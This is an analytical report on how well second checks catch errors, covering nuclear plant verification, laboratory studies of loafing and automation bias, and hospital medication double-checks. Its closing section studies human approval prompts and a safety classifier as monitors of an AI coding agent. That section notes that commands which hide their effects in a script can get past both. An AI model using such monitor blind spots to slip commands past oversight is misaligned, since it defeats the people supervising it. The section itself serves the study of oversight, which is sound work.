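Israel estimated an error rate from his cases. He assumed that each of about 100 plants had 10,000 opportunities a year to leave something in the wrong position, or four million in total over four years. His roughly 200 events would then mean one error per 20,000 opportunities. One plant operator had recorded ten times as many errors as it had to report, so he also calculated the rate for 2,000 events, which is one error per 2,000 opportunities. Nobody had counted the opportunities, and if each plant had only 1,000 a year, both error rates would be ten times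 higher.

These are the errors that remained after any checking. They provide almost no evidence about the value of the verifiers, because very different combinations of performers and verifiers would leave the same number of errors. For example, each row below ends with one error in 2,000.

| Performer's errors | Share the verifier misses | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
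| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | All | 1 in 2,000 |

The verifiers remove nine out of ten errors in the first row and none in the last. Many of the opportunities may also have had no verifier, which makes the overall rate even harder to interpret.

Israel's judgement that the safety effect was small has somewhat better support, but his calculation has a flaw. He divided the roughly 30 events that involved more than one component by four million opportunities, which gave a probability of about 0.000008 that an error would disable a whole system. He then compared this probability with the share of time that safety systems are unavailable, which is a different kind of quantity.

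A fairer comparison needs the length of each outage. Thirty events over 400 plant-years is about one per plant every 13 years. If each event disabled a system for four days, and the events were spread evenly over ten systems, each system would be unavailable for about 0.00008 of the time. That is ten times his figure but still far below the 0.001 to 0.01 he cites for systems with two redundant trains. It does fall within his range for systems with three. His conclusion therefore probably holds for most systems but is less secure for the most reliable ones.

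A plant can't learn how well its verifiers perform unless it also records the errors they catch. DOE already wants verifiers to report disagreements to a supervisor, so the data could exist. If verifiers found 90 real errors in a year, and later tests and inspections revealed another 10 that they had missed, they would have caught at most 90%, and less if other errors were still undiscovered.

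## What laboratory experiments show about shared checking

Experimenters can plant faults, so they know how many a checker missed. A plant manager who has only signed forms usually does not know this. Experimenters can also have some people check alone and others with a partner, and compare the results.

A checker with a partner may miss a fault for any of three reasons, which people often confuse. She may try less hard because someone else shares the job, which is called social loafing. She may trust a partner who has seldom been wrong. Or she may have grown used to finding nothing because faults are rare, in which case she might well have missed the fault alone too. The choice of remedy depends on the reason. For example, hiding the partner's results would remove a reason to trust the partner, but it wouldn't make faults any less rare.

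### Two people at one screen

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a crew of two catches a computer's mistakes better than one person. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. They flew four simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges. A computerized aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The experimenters told everyone that the map and gauges were always right but the aid sometimes made mistakes. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

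On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either number. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction, which is a little like adding a signature space to a form. Only teaching students about the errors people make with such aids helped. Those who had this lesson followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

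This was a poor test of independent verification. The pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve and could help only by telling the pilot what they noticed. The experimenters also did not record how much each person looked at the gauges, so the co-pilots may have been loafing or just busy. In a parallel study at NASA, crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error, but no pilots worked alone for comparison.

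### Counting the checks

Researchers in Berlin directly recorded how participants checked an automated system in a simulated chemical plant. Participants had three jobs: ordering chemicals by mental arithmetic, changing coolant by opening and closing valves, and monitoring the automated system, which reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. They could accept the report or click to see the raw data behind it. A full cross-check required two readings.

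Domeinski and colleagues used this kind of task in 2007 and found that people who believed a crewmate was watching the same system cross-checked it less than people who worked alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same with 46 participants. Those with a crewmate were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure. However, neither study compared a pair's combined performance with that of one person working alone. The solo operators checked nearly everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

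Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) with 36 participants, 35 of them students. Partners sat at neighboring workstations with a partition between them and were told not to talk. They knew that a cross-check by either partner would count for both and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team. Everyone saw 144 automated reports in about 48 minutes.

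| | Reports fully cross-checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| Each member of a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| The pair together | 125.0 | 87% |

The drop from 78% to 59% is good evidence of loafing. Partners could not see each other's results, so they had no record of good work to trust, and the automation was equally reliable for everyone. Part of the drop may have been a sensible division of labor, since participants had two other tasks to do. Cymek and colleagues did not report scores on those tasks, so it is hard to know whether partners put the time into them or just relaxed.

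They concluded that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but this conclusion is too strong. By the break-even calculation, two partners beat one person who manages 78% as long as each manages more than 53%, and these partners managed 59%. The pairs did somewhat better, but if the two groups were equal in size, there were only nine pairs, too few to distinguish a modest advantage from none.

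More worryingly, the pairs lost most of their lead during the 48-minute session, which was much shorter than a verifier's shift. They were ahead for roughly the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more as they got used to the job, while partners checked slightly less.

The automation never failed in that experiment, so it couldn't measure missed failures. The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) did include failures. People who shared the monitoring, and expected only the team's results to count, made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

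If partners miss failures independently, a 25% drop in each partner's detection rate cancels the pair's advantage only when a person working alone finds about 89% of the failures or more. If a person alone finds 80%, each partner would find 60% and the pair 84%. So Cymek's pairs showed no clear advantage either because the solo operators were excellent, because partners tended to miss the same failures, or because variation between people hid a small advantage.

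### Expecting someone to look at your own results

In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people who shared the work but expected individual feedback at the end each cross-checked about as much as someone working alone and found about as many failures. With this expectation, pairs did better than one person. Manzey and colleagues had already found that individual feedback reduced loafing, though their results suggest that some may remain.

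Participants received the feedback only after the session, so they could not have improved by learning from their mistakes. They kept checking because they expected someone to count what each of them had done. This fits a theory by the psychologists Karau and Williams, which the Berlin researchers draw on. According to the theory, people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect that effort to help produce a result they value. When only the team's score counts and one diligent person can do all the checking, either partner can easily feel dispensable.

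The Berlin software logged every click, so a participant who skipped a check could expect the log to show it. Initials on a form do not provide the same accountability because, as at the Summer plant, they identify only who signed.

Telling people that they are accountable may do much less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits and found no significant effect on how well they handled automation errors. Afterwards, the researchers noticed that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, but it is equally possible that careful pilots tend to feel accountable, in which case a manager can't produce the effect with a briefing.

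A plant cannot give a verifier feedback on errors that nobody has found. To reproduce the Berlin result, it would have to log the checks themselves or introduce known faults.

### Checking after someone reliable

In the Berlin monitoring experiments, partners worked side by side without seeing each other's answers, but a verifier often works second and may know a good deal about the person who went first. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes two studies of how such knowledge changes the work. In 1997 Conte and Jacobs had people look for 12 errors in transcripts, either alone or in a sequence with a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer. People made more errors when they thought the partner was reliable than when they worked alone or with a less reliable partner. In a 2011 monitoring study by Marold, participants who were told their partner was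 motivated put in less effort than people working alone, while those told their partner might be slacking worked harder to compensate.

Loafing alone can't explain Marold's result, because both groups shared the job to the same extent. The results differed because the groups had different expectations of the partner.

People also form such expectations from experience. In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in 2022, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see how well the first had done. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the first checker turned out to be nearly perfect, the second checkers checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

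Cymek and colleagues then replaced the first checker with a robot. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record where the student looked and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others were told that an industrial robot arm had already inspected their boards and marked the defects. In fact, the robot only simulated the inspection, and the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but covered only 19 of the 24 defects on the last 80.

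Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, while students working after the robot found 3.3. The evidence for a real difference is moderate, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give between 0.05 and 0.07.

If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the last 80 boards come out as follows.

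| Who checked the boards | Defects found, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Robot only | 19 |
| Student only, at the average rate for the session | about 19 |
| Robot, then a student | 22.3 |
| Robot, then a student as thorough as those working alone | 23.2 |

The second check was therefore well worth having, even though the students did it less well. But 1.7 defects got through, more than double the expected 0.8. By the THERP formulas, the degree of dependence was about 0.22, between "moderate" at 0.14 and "high" at 0.5. This figure is rough because there were five defects and about 20 students in each group, but unlike Yang and Park's estimates, it comes from people checking someone else's work.

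Skitka found a similar mix of help and harm in another experiment with 80 students and the flight simulator. Students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 0.18. But over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and the others to 84. Judging a partner by the total score can therefore hide the harm, which is concentrated in the cases a second check is meant to catch, where the partner is wrong.

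Both groups of circuit-board students uncovered about 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it and said that they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. If so, neither a supervisor watching them nor a log of their mouse movements would have revealed the problem. Only planted faults would reveal it, although a log of completed checks can identify people who skip them.

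The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. Students working alone had an unmarked defect on roughly one board in four throughout the session, while those with the robot had none on the first 240 boards and five on the last 80. Having so few to find could have dulled their attention, however they felt about the robot. Separating the two causes would take a third group, working alone on boards with equally few defects. Outside the laboratory, the two causes nearly always occur together, because a good first checker makes the remaining errors rare.

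### A partner who makes visible mistakes

Bertović expected her experiments on inspecting metal parts to show loafing, but they did not. She recruited trainees, instructors and researchers in non-destructive testing, a way of finding flaws without damaging the part. They examined ultrasonic images of components of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel and had to find and measure 37 indications of possible defects.

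In the first experiment, 29 people did the job twice, once alone and once believing that a colleague would repeat it after them. They did about equally well each time, missing one indication on average and getting the size of five or six wrong. This is some evidence that performers don't become less careful when they know a verifier will check their work.

In the second experiment, 55 people acted as verifiers and checked a report supposedly written by another inspector. It contained 13 errors: three missing indications, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Bertović told some of them that the inspector had years of experience, but this made no difference, probably because they could see how poor the report was. Most rated their own work above the inspector's. Their corrected reports had fewer missing indications and fewer false alarms, but just as many wrong sizes. They were evidently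 willing to search the picture again for missing indications, but checking a size meant measuring again, pixel by pixel, and they may have been readier to accept the reported size.

The trainees may also have tried harder than ordinary students because the work was relevant to their careers, as Bertović suggests. Nobody in the second experiment worked from a blank report, so it can't show whether reading the inspector's figures made participants worse at measuring than they would have been alone.

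### Missing what is hardly ever there

Wolfe and colleagues studied how a target's rarity affects people searching alone. People missed the target of a visual search 7% of the time when it was present in half the trials and 30% of the time when it was present in 1% of trials, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and cancers in mammograms.

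When targets are rare, searchers become less inclined to report one, so they find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms. They also decide sooner that nothing is there and look directly at fewer objects, as eye-tracking studies in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that in many misses, people had seen the target but answered "no" too quickly out of habit. When the experimenters let them correct their last answer, they often did. The pause in a self-check might be enough to catch those errors, but it would not help someone who never looked at the right spot.

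Trained professionals also show the effect. Readers of mammograms missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists airport security officers among those affected. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Wrong valves would be about as rare for the verifier at pump A if the performer left three in 1,000 in the wrong position. Her job is easier in one respect, because she checks the position of each valve on a list, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image. The percentages for mammograms may not apply to her.

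When faults are rare, two checkers can both become less likely to catch them, even if neither influences the other. If each misses 7% of faults when faults are common, and their misses are unrelated, both miss about one fault in 200. If each misses 30% when faults are rare, both miss about one in 11. The second checker still catches most of the faults the first missed, but a much smaller share than tests with many faults would suggest.

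Whether two checkers' misses are unrelated depends partly on the fault. *Errors in visual search* (2024) reports that misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely random, so a second look can catch what the first missed. With faint targets, people tended to miss the same ones again, so a second look under the same conditions helps less. Drawing attention to the targets that people would otherwise overlook had some success. These results support giving the verifier better light or a different instrument when the fault is hard to see.

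Most attempts to improve the detection of rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having two searchers work together. The only one that increased detection was giving searchers short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but it also led to more false alarms. This method is similar to seeding errors in the work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserting known targets did not help readers find more cancers than double screening, which adds a second reader.

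### From students to trained operators

Most participants in the experiments on shared checking were students who had learned the task that day, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A licensed operator knows the equipment, and if she misses a valve, she may lose her job or a colleague may die. Bertović's results suggest that people may loaf less when the work matters to them.

Other differences suggest the opposite. People tend to behave well when they know a researcher is recording them, which makes loafing hard to produce in a laboratory. Linda Onnasch, the senior researcher on the circuit-board study, says in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. This is her judgment, as her own experiment lasted only 90 minutes, but it is plausible because partners in the 2016 experiment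 were already checking less within an hour.

The evidence from professionals is strongest for rarity, where radiologists and security officers show the same weakness as students. It is thinner for trust in automation, where pilots made the same kinds of error but researchers did not always have a proper comparison group. It is thinnest for loafing, where the participants closest to professionals in these studies were Bertović's trainees and instructors, who did not loaf. A plant would therefore be wrong to assume that its verifiers find 25% fewer errors because they work in pairs. The direction of the effect and the finding that individual feedback reversed it are more likely to carry over than the percentage. Dietlind Cymek, who led the circuit-board study, told Brewer Gillham that finding the real size of the problem would take workplace tests with skilled people who do the job every day.

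## What hospital studies show about double-checking

Hospital studies come closest to the workplace tests that Cymek called for. In many hospitals, two trained nurses must check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose, and they do this many times a day. An observer can record how the second nurse made the check and what the patient received, and someone else can later compare those notes with the prescription. Medication errors are also common enough to count, which is rarely true of errors with valves.

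Hospitals use "independent" more loosely than the nuclear industry does. It usually means neither nurse tells the other what to expect, though they may stand side by side. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organization, gives an example of a primed check in *Independent Double Checks* (2019). A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" To keep the check independent, she would have to hand over the syringe, the vial and the prescription without saying what was in the syringe.

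### Five thousand doses in Sydney

Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues studied nurses in a Sydney children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Over 22 weeks in 2016, seven trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers could not see the medication charts. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' notes with the charts. Except for mistakes in timing, any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error.

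Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, or 69%. Two nurses completed a check on 3,332 of these, but only 36 checks were independent. In the other 3,296, one nurse told the other at least one detail that the second nurse should have found for herself, much as the performer at River Bend pointed out the switches to his verifier. The policy set out each nurse's part step by step and included a flow chart. The nurses also knew that someone was watching, which would normally make people follow a rule more closely.

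| | Doses | Doses with at least one error | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check required, not completed by two nurses | 231 | 42% | 71 |
| Check required, completed by two nurses | 3,332 | 41% | 72 |
| Check optional, not completed by two nurses | 1,161 | 34% | 37 |
| Check optional, completed by two nurses | 416 | 26% | 29 |

Where policy required the check, a second nurse made no detectable difference to the error rate. After adjusting for 13 features of the patients, nurses and circumstances, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a second nurse, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. If 42% of doses have an error without a second nurse, that interval corresponds to an error rate of roughly 32% to 47% with one. A large benefit from primed checks is therefore unlikely, but the data don't rule out a modest one.

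Observers saw only 43 independent checks (36 where double-checking was required and seven where it was optional), so Westbrook and colleagues pooled them with the primed checks and gave no separate error rate. At the hospital's usual error rate, the 36 required checks would have included only about 15 doses with an error, too few to show whether independence helped.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for her. Westbrook and colleagues calculated that, at 1,800 doses a day, second checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, cites the same study but gives figures of about 300 hours a day and $4.5 million, based on more than 3,000 doses a day. By either estimate, the hospital was spending a lot on checks that nurses almost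 never did as its policy intended.

### How the ward figures could mislead

The nurses themselves decided which doses got a second check. If they skipped it for doses that looked easy, the double-checked doses would have been harder on average, making double-checking look less useful than it was, whereas skipping it when rushed would make it look more useful. There is some sign of rushing. Among doses that required a double-check, nurses were multitasking during 24% of those without a completed check and 19% of those with one. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for how tricky a nurse thought a calculation was.

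The analysis also treated the 104 incomplete double-checks recorded across the whole study as if no second nurse had been involved. If most of these were among the required checks, nearly half of the 231 doses in the first row had a partial second check, and the comparison would understate the benefit of a full one.

The second nurse may have had no chance to catch some errors. The checks listed in the policy included the order, the dose calculation and the preparation, but did not specifically mention infusion speed. A wrong speed still counted as an error, even if the first nurse set it after the second nurse had left.

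Optional checks look better. When nurses chose to have a second check, the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower, a statistically significant difference. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses may be good at judging when they need help. The types of error give this some support. With a second check, dose errors fell from 29 to 17 per 100 doses, while all other errors together rose from about 8 to 12. A generally vigilant second nurse should have reduced both, but the pattern makes sense if nurses asked for help mainly with doses. It would also make sense if the nurses who asked for a check were more careful with doses anyway, and an observational study cannot separate the two explanations.

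### Planting errors for pairs of nurses

Nurses in a randomized simulation do not choose when to double-check. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient. Twenty-one pairs gave insulin, which hospital policy required them to double-check, and the other 22 gave midazolam, a sedative that needed only one check.

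Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) caught a planted dose error, compared with two of the 22 single-check pairs (9%), but with so few pairs the difference could be chance. The result was clearer for a vial of the wrong drug, which 100% of the double-checking pairs and 54% of the single-check pairs noticed. The vial comparison probably covers only about half of the pairs, because its published odds ratio matches 11 out of 11 against 7 out of 13.

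Using different drugs weakens the trial, because nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the policy. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Sometimes the second nurse made things worse by hurrying the first nurse or wrongly reassuring her when she had doubts. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, who reviewed the trial, report that independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. This is the most direct comparison of the two in these studies, but there were very few pairs, and they decided for themselves how to check.

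### What happened when nurses had to check independently

Westbrook's group published a larger trial in March 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses gave some sets of medicines with one nurse checking and others with an independent double-check. The researchers randomized the order of the two types of check and the sets of medicines. The 1,160 doses included 640 chances to detect an error.

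The last column below shows what two nurses would find if each were as good as one nurse working alone and their misses were unrelated.

| Clinical experience | One nurse found | Two nurses found | Two nurses, if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, independent double-checking raised detection by 11% after adjustment (confidence interval 1% to 21%) and took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The gain was much smaller than independence should have produced. The overall figures imply a THERP dependence of about 0.49, almost exactly the handbook's "high" level, even though the nurses were supposed to keep their findings to themselves.

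All of the gain came from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose by 26% after adjustment. Their result was close to what would be expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated, with an implied dependence of about 0.17. Nurses with less than five years' experience showed no gain. Their raw detection rate was lower with two nurses than with one, though the difference was well within chance.

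The trial also found evidence of social loafing among trained professionals, which laboratory studies had mostly shown in students. The researchers compared how well nurses detected errors alone and as the first checker of a pair. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors alone. Westbrook writes that nurses overall were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". That figure must describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together found more errors than single nurses did.

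Loafing by the first nurse only partly explains the result among early-career nurses, because the second check seems to have been weak as well. If these nurses found 73% of errors alone, and did 26% better alone than as first checker, they found about 58% as first checker. A second nurse who caught 73% of the remaining errors would have brought the total to 89%. The actual total was 67%, so the second nurse seems to have caught only about a fifth of the errors the first nurse missed. This calculation is rough, partly because some early-career nurses may have had an experienced partner.

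Deference is one possible explanation. A junior nurse may hesitate to contradict a colleague, or drop a doubt when a more experienced partner seems untroubled, as happened in some of Douglass's pairs. The early-career nurses did better than their seniors when working alone, which is harder to explain. Perhaps their training was more recent, or they relied less on habit. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so hospitals should be cautious about assigning checks by seniority on this evidence.

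Even this trial could not show that a second check works because it is independent, since it compared independent checks with single checks and had no group that made primed ones. The Sydney study includes a figure for primed checks, but it comes from a different setting and uses a different measure of error. The two studies are consistent with independent checks being better than primed ones, but they do not prove it. They also suggest that people's failures are still related when they are asked to keep quiet.

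Wards may also be unable to reproduce the trial's conditions. Westbrook reports that nurses who took part overwhelmingly said independent checks were not feasible on busy wards.

### How Koyama and ISMP read the same studies

Koyama and colleagues had already concluded in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) that there was too little evidence to say whether a check by two nurses was better than a check by one. They found 13 studies, of which six measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Only two of the three studies they rated as good compared error rates or detection. One was Douglass's trial, and the other was a Finnish study of 1,058 doses, in which the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. The Finnish study was not randomized, so it has the same weakness as the Sydney study.

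The weaker studies show how much error rates depend on how researchers count errors. In a 1992 Australian trial with more than 129,000 doses, Kruse and colleagues recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. Observers in Sydney counted roughly 700 per 1,000 where checks were required. The patients, drugs and definitions differed, but much of the gap probably arose because Kruse and colleagues relied on charts and on staff reporting their own mistakes. In another trial, on insulin, researchers counted errors from anonymous self-reports after double-checks but from medical records after single checks, so underreporting by nurses alone could have made the double-checked group look safer.

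The evidence for double-checking is weaker than ISMP suggested in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019), where it objected that all seven studies comparing single and double checks had shown fewer errors with double-checking. In a study of 12 rural hospitals, for example, nine of the ten errors that occurred with double checks reached the patient, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks. These numbers are very small and are little guide to how often errors occurred, but they do not favor double-checking.

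ISMP's stronger argument was that more than half of the studies covered all kinds of medicine. ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few of the most dangerous drugs and tasks, and advises against requiring them for all children or all high-risk drugs. A study that finds little benefit from checking everything doesn't show whether careful checks of a few drugs and tasks would help.

ISMP also claims that independent checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% figure comes from pharmacy studies, including one in which researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample orders. Pharmacists can often check a finished product at a counter, away from the patient and the person who prepared it. In the 2026 trial, two nurses missed about two-thirds as many errors as one nurse did, which would reduce an error rate of 10% to only about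 6.6%. A hospital considering bedside checks should expect a reduction closer to the one in the trial.

### Fewer checks, with a reason for each

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double-checks, while ISMP wants to keep a small number, so they agree that the Sydney hospital's policy covered far too many doses. They differ mainly over who should decide when a second check is needed. Westbrook would leave this to nurses, while ISMP would have each hospital decide in advance, based on which errors could do the most harm and whether a second person is the best way to catch them.

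Nurses' judgment may not be enough. When checks were optional in Sydney, nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to use them, but nurses at that stage gained nothing from the independent checks in the 2026 trial. In a study of 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital, nurses followed most of the double-checking steps at least 90% of the time but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, even though it is one of the steps where working out the answer separately should help most.

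ISMP's approach can also remove checks that add little. In one of its examples, a doctor calculates a cancer patient's body surface area, a computer recalculates it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists confirm it, but nobody checks whether the chemotherapy is due on that day of the treatment cycle. A pharmacist checking the schedule could catch an error that everyone else would miss, and would therefore add much more than another nurse repeating the calculation.

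ISMP considers barcode scanning at the bedside more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but would consider using a second nurse to check infusion pump settings. When a person does the check, the wording of the task can greatly affect how many errors they catch. In a simulation by White and colleagues, second nurses noticed 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

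Westbrook supports her case with a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues of an American pediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, reported errors, length of stay and deaths did not increase. These results suggest that the change caused no obvious harm, but staff reports miss most errors, and Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm. A moderate rise in errors could therefore have gone unnoticed.

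*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a British study now under way that should give better evidence. The researchers plan to make single checks the default in six services at three hospital trusts, with observers measuring errors before and after the change. A nurse who is unsure can ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation, without repeating the whole check. The study has no randomized comparison and mainly tests whether the change is practical, so the larger trial planned to follow it will have to assess safety.

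### Applying the results to other procedures

The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is the gap between completed checks and independent ones, which the nuclear event reviews could illustrate but not measure. In Sydney, nurses made more than nine in ten of the required checks, but only about one in a hundred was independent. An auditor who looked only at signatures would have found the first figure but not the second.

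Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% called for independent checks, while only 26% explained how to make one or why independence mattered. Adding this explanation to the other policies would be easy and sensible, but it may not be enough to close the gap, because the Sydney hospital's policy already included it.

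The obstacles are often practical. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague hindered double-checking. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, described the second checks observed as "largely performative" and attributed this to a lack of time, poor coordination and the checking nurses' perception of the risk. An independent check takes longer than a primed one, so people under pressure in any industry will tend to drift toward priming unless the schedule allows time for an independent check.

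The detection rates are much less transferable. The 2026 simulations had about 55 errors per 100 doses, whereas pump A's verifier might see three wrong valves in 1,000. People find a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, so she could do worse than the nurses. But she compares each valve with one required position, while a nurse has to consider the patient, the drug, the calculation and the preparation. She also works apart from the performer, although a confusing label or noisy room can still mislead both people, as Pfeiffer (2020) points out for hospitals.

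The harm from waiting also differs between settings. An idle pump can usually wait an hour for a verifier, but a late dose may harm a child who is in pain or has a serious infection. A hospital could therefore be right to drop a check that a power plant should keep, even if both checks caught the same share of errors.

Some second signatures also have a purpose unrelated to accuracy. All 82 English trusts require a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, partly to prevent theft. A primed check may do little to catch a wrong dose, but a witness can still make it harder for a nurse to steal the drug. Before removing a second check, managers need to find out whether anyone relies on it for anything besides catching mistakes.

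## What happens when people approve AI agents' actions

A second check took a nurse in Sydney more than six minutes. A developer supervising an AI coding agent can do one by pressing a single key to approve an action, and may have to do this dozens or hundreds of times a day.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and act on the computer, for instance by editing files or running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before running a command and shows it to the user, who can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. This approval gate has no written criterion, so the user has to decide on the spot what is acceptable.

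Approval prompts often give the user little information about the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a user who approves it without opening the file hasn't checked the code that will run.

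Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, blocks commands it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. In the terms used for valves and medicines, the agent's account of its work does not prime the classifier, whereas a user has often just read that account.

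### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic compared the two kinds of check in an experiment it published in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

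The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The fall looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests that almost always deserve approval. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise said that they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. But testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start, which could explain some of the fall. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random.

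Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Shorter sessions would help only a little. Testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from other work, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care what happened in a test environment.

The 5% figure is close to the rate at which people refuse permission prompts in ordinary use, which Anthropic reports as 3%. Most of those ordinary prompts are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, then by the fiftieth prompt they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

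### What people and the classifier both missed

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

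People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116.

Each check was made without the other's answer, so loafing and misplaced trust in a partner can't explain the gap. The most likely link is the commands themselves. For example, a command that hides its effect in a script could fool a person and a classifier for the same reason, much as a bad label misleads both performer and verifier.

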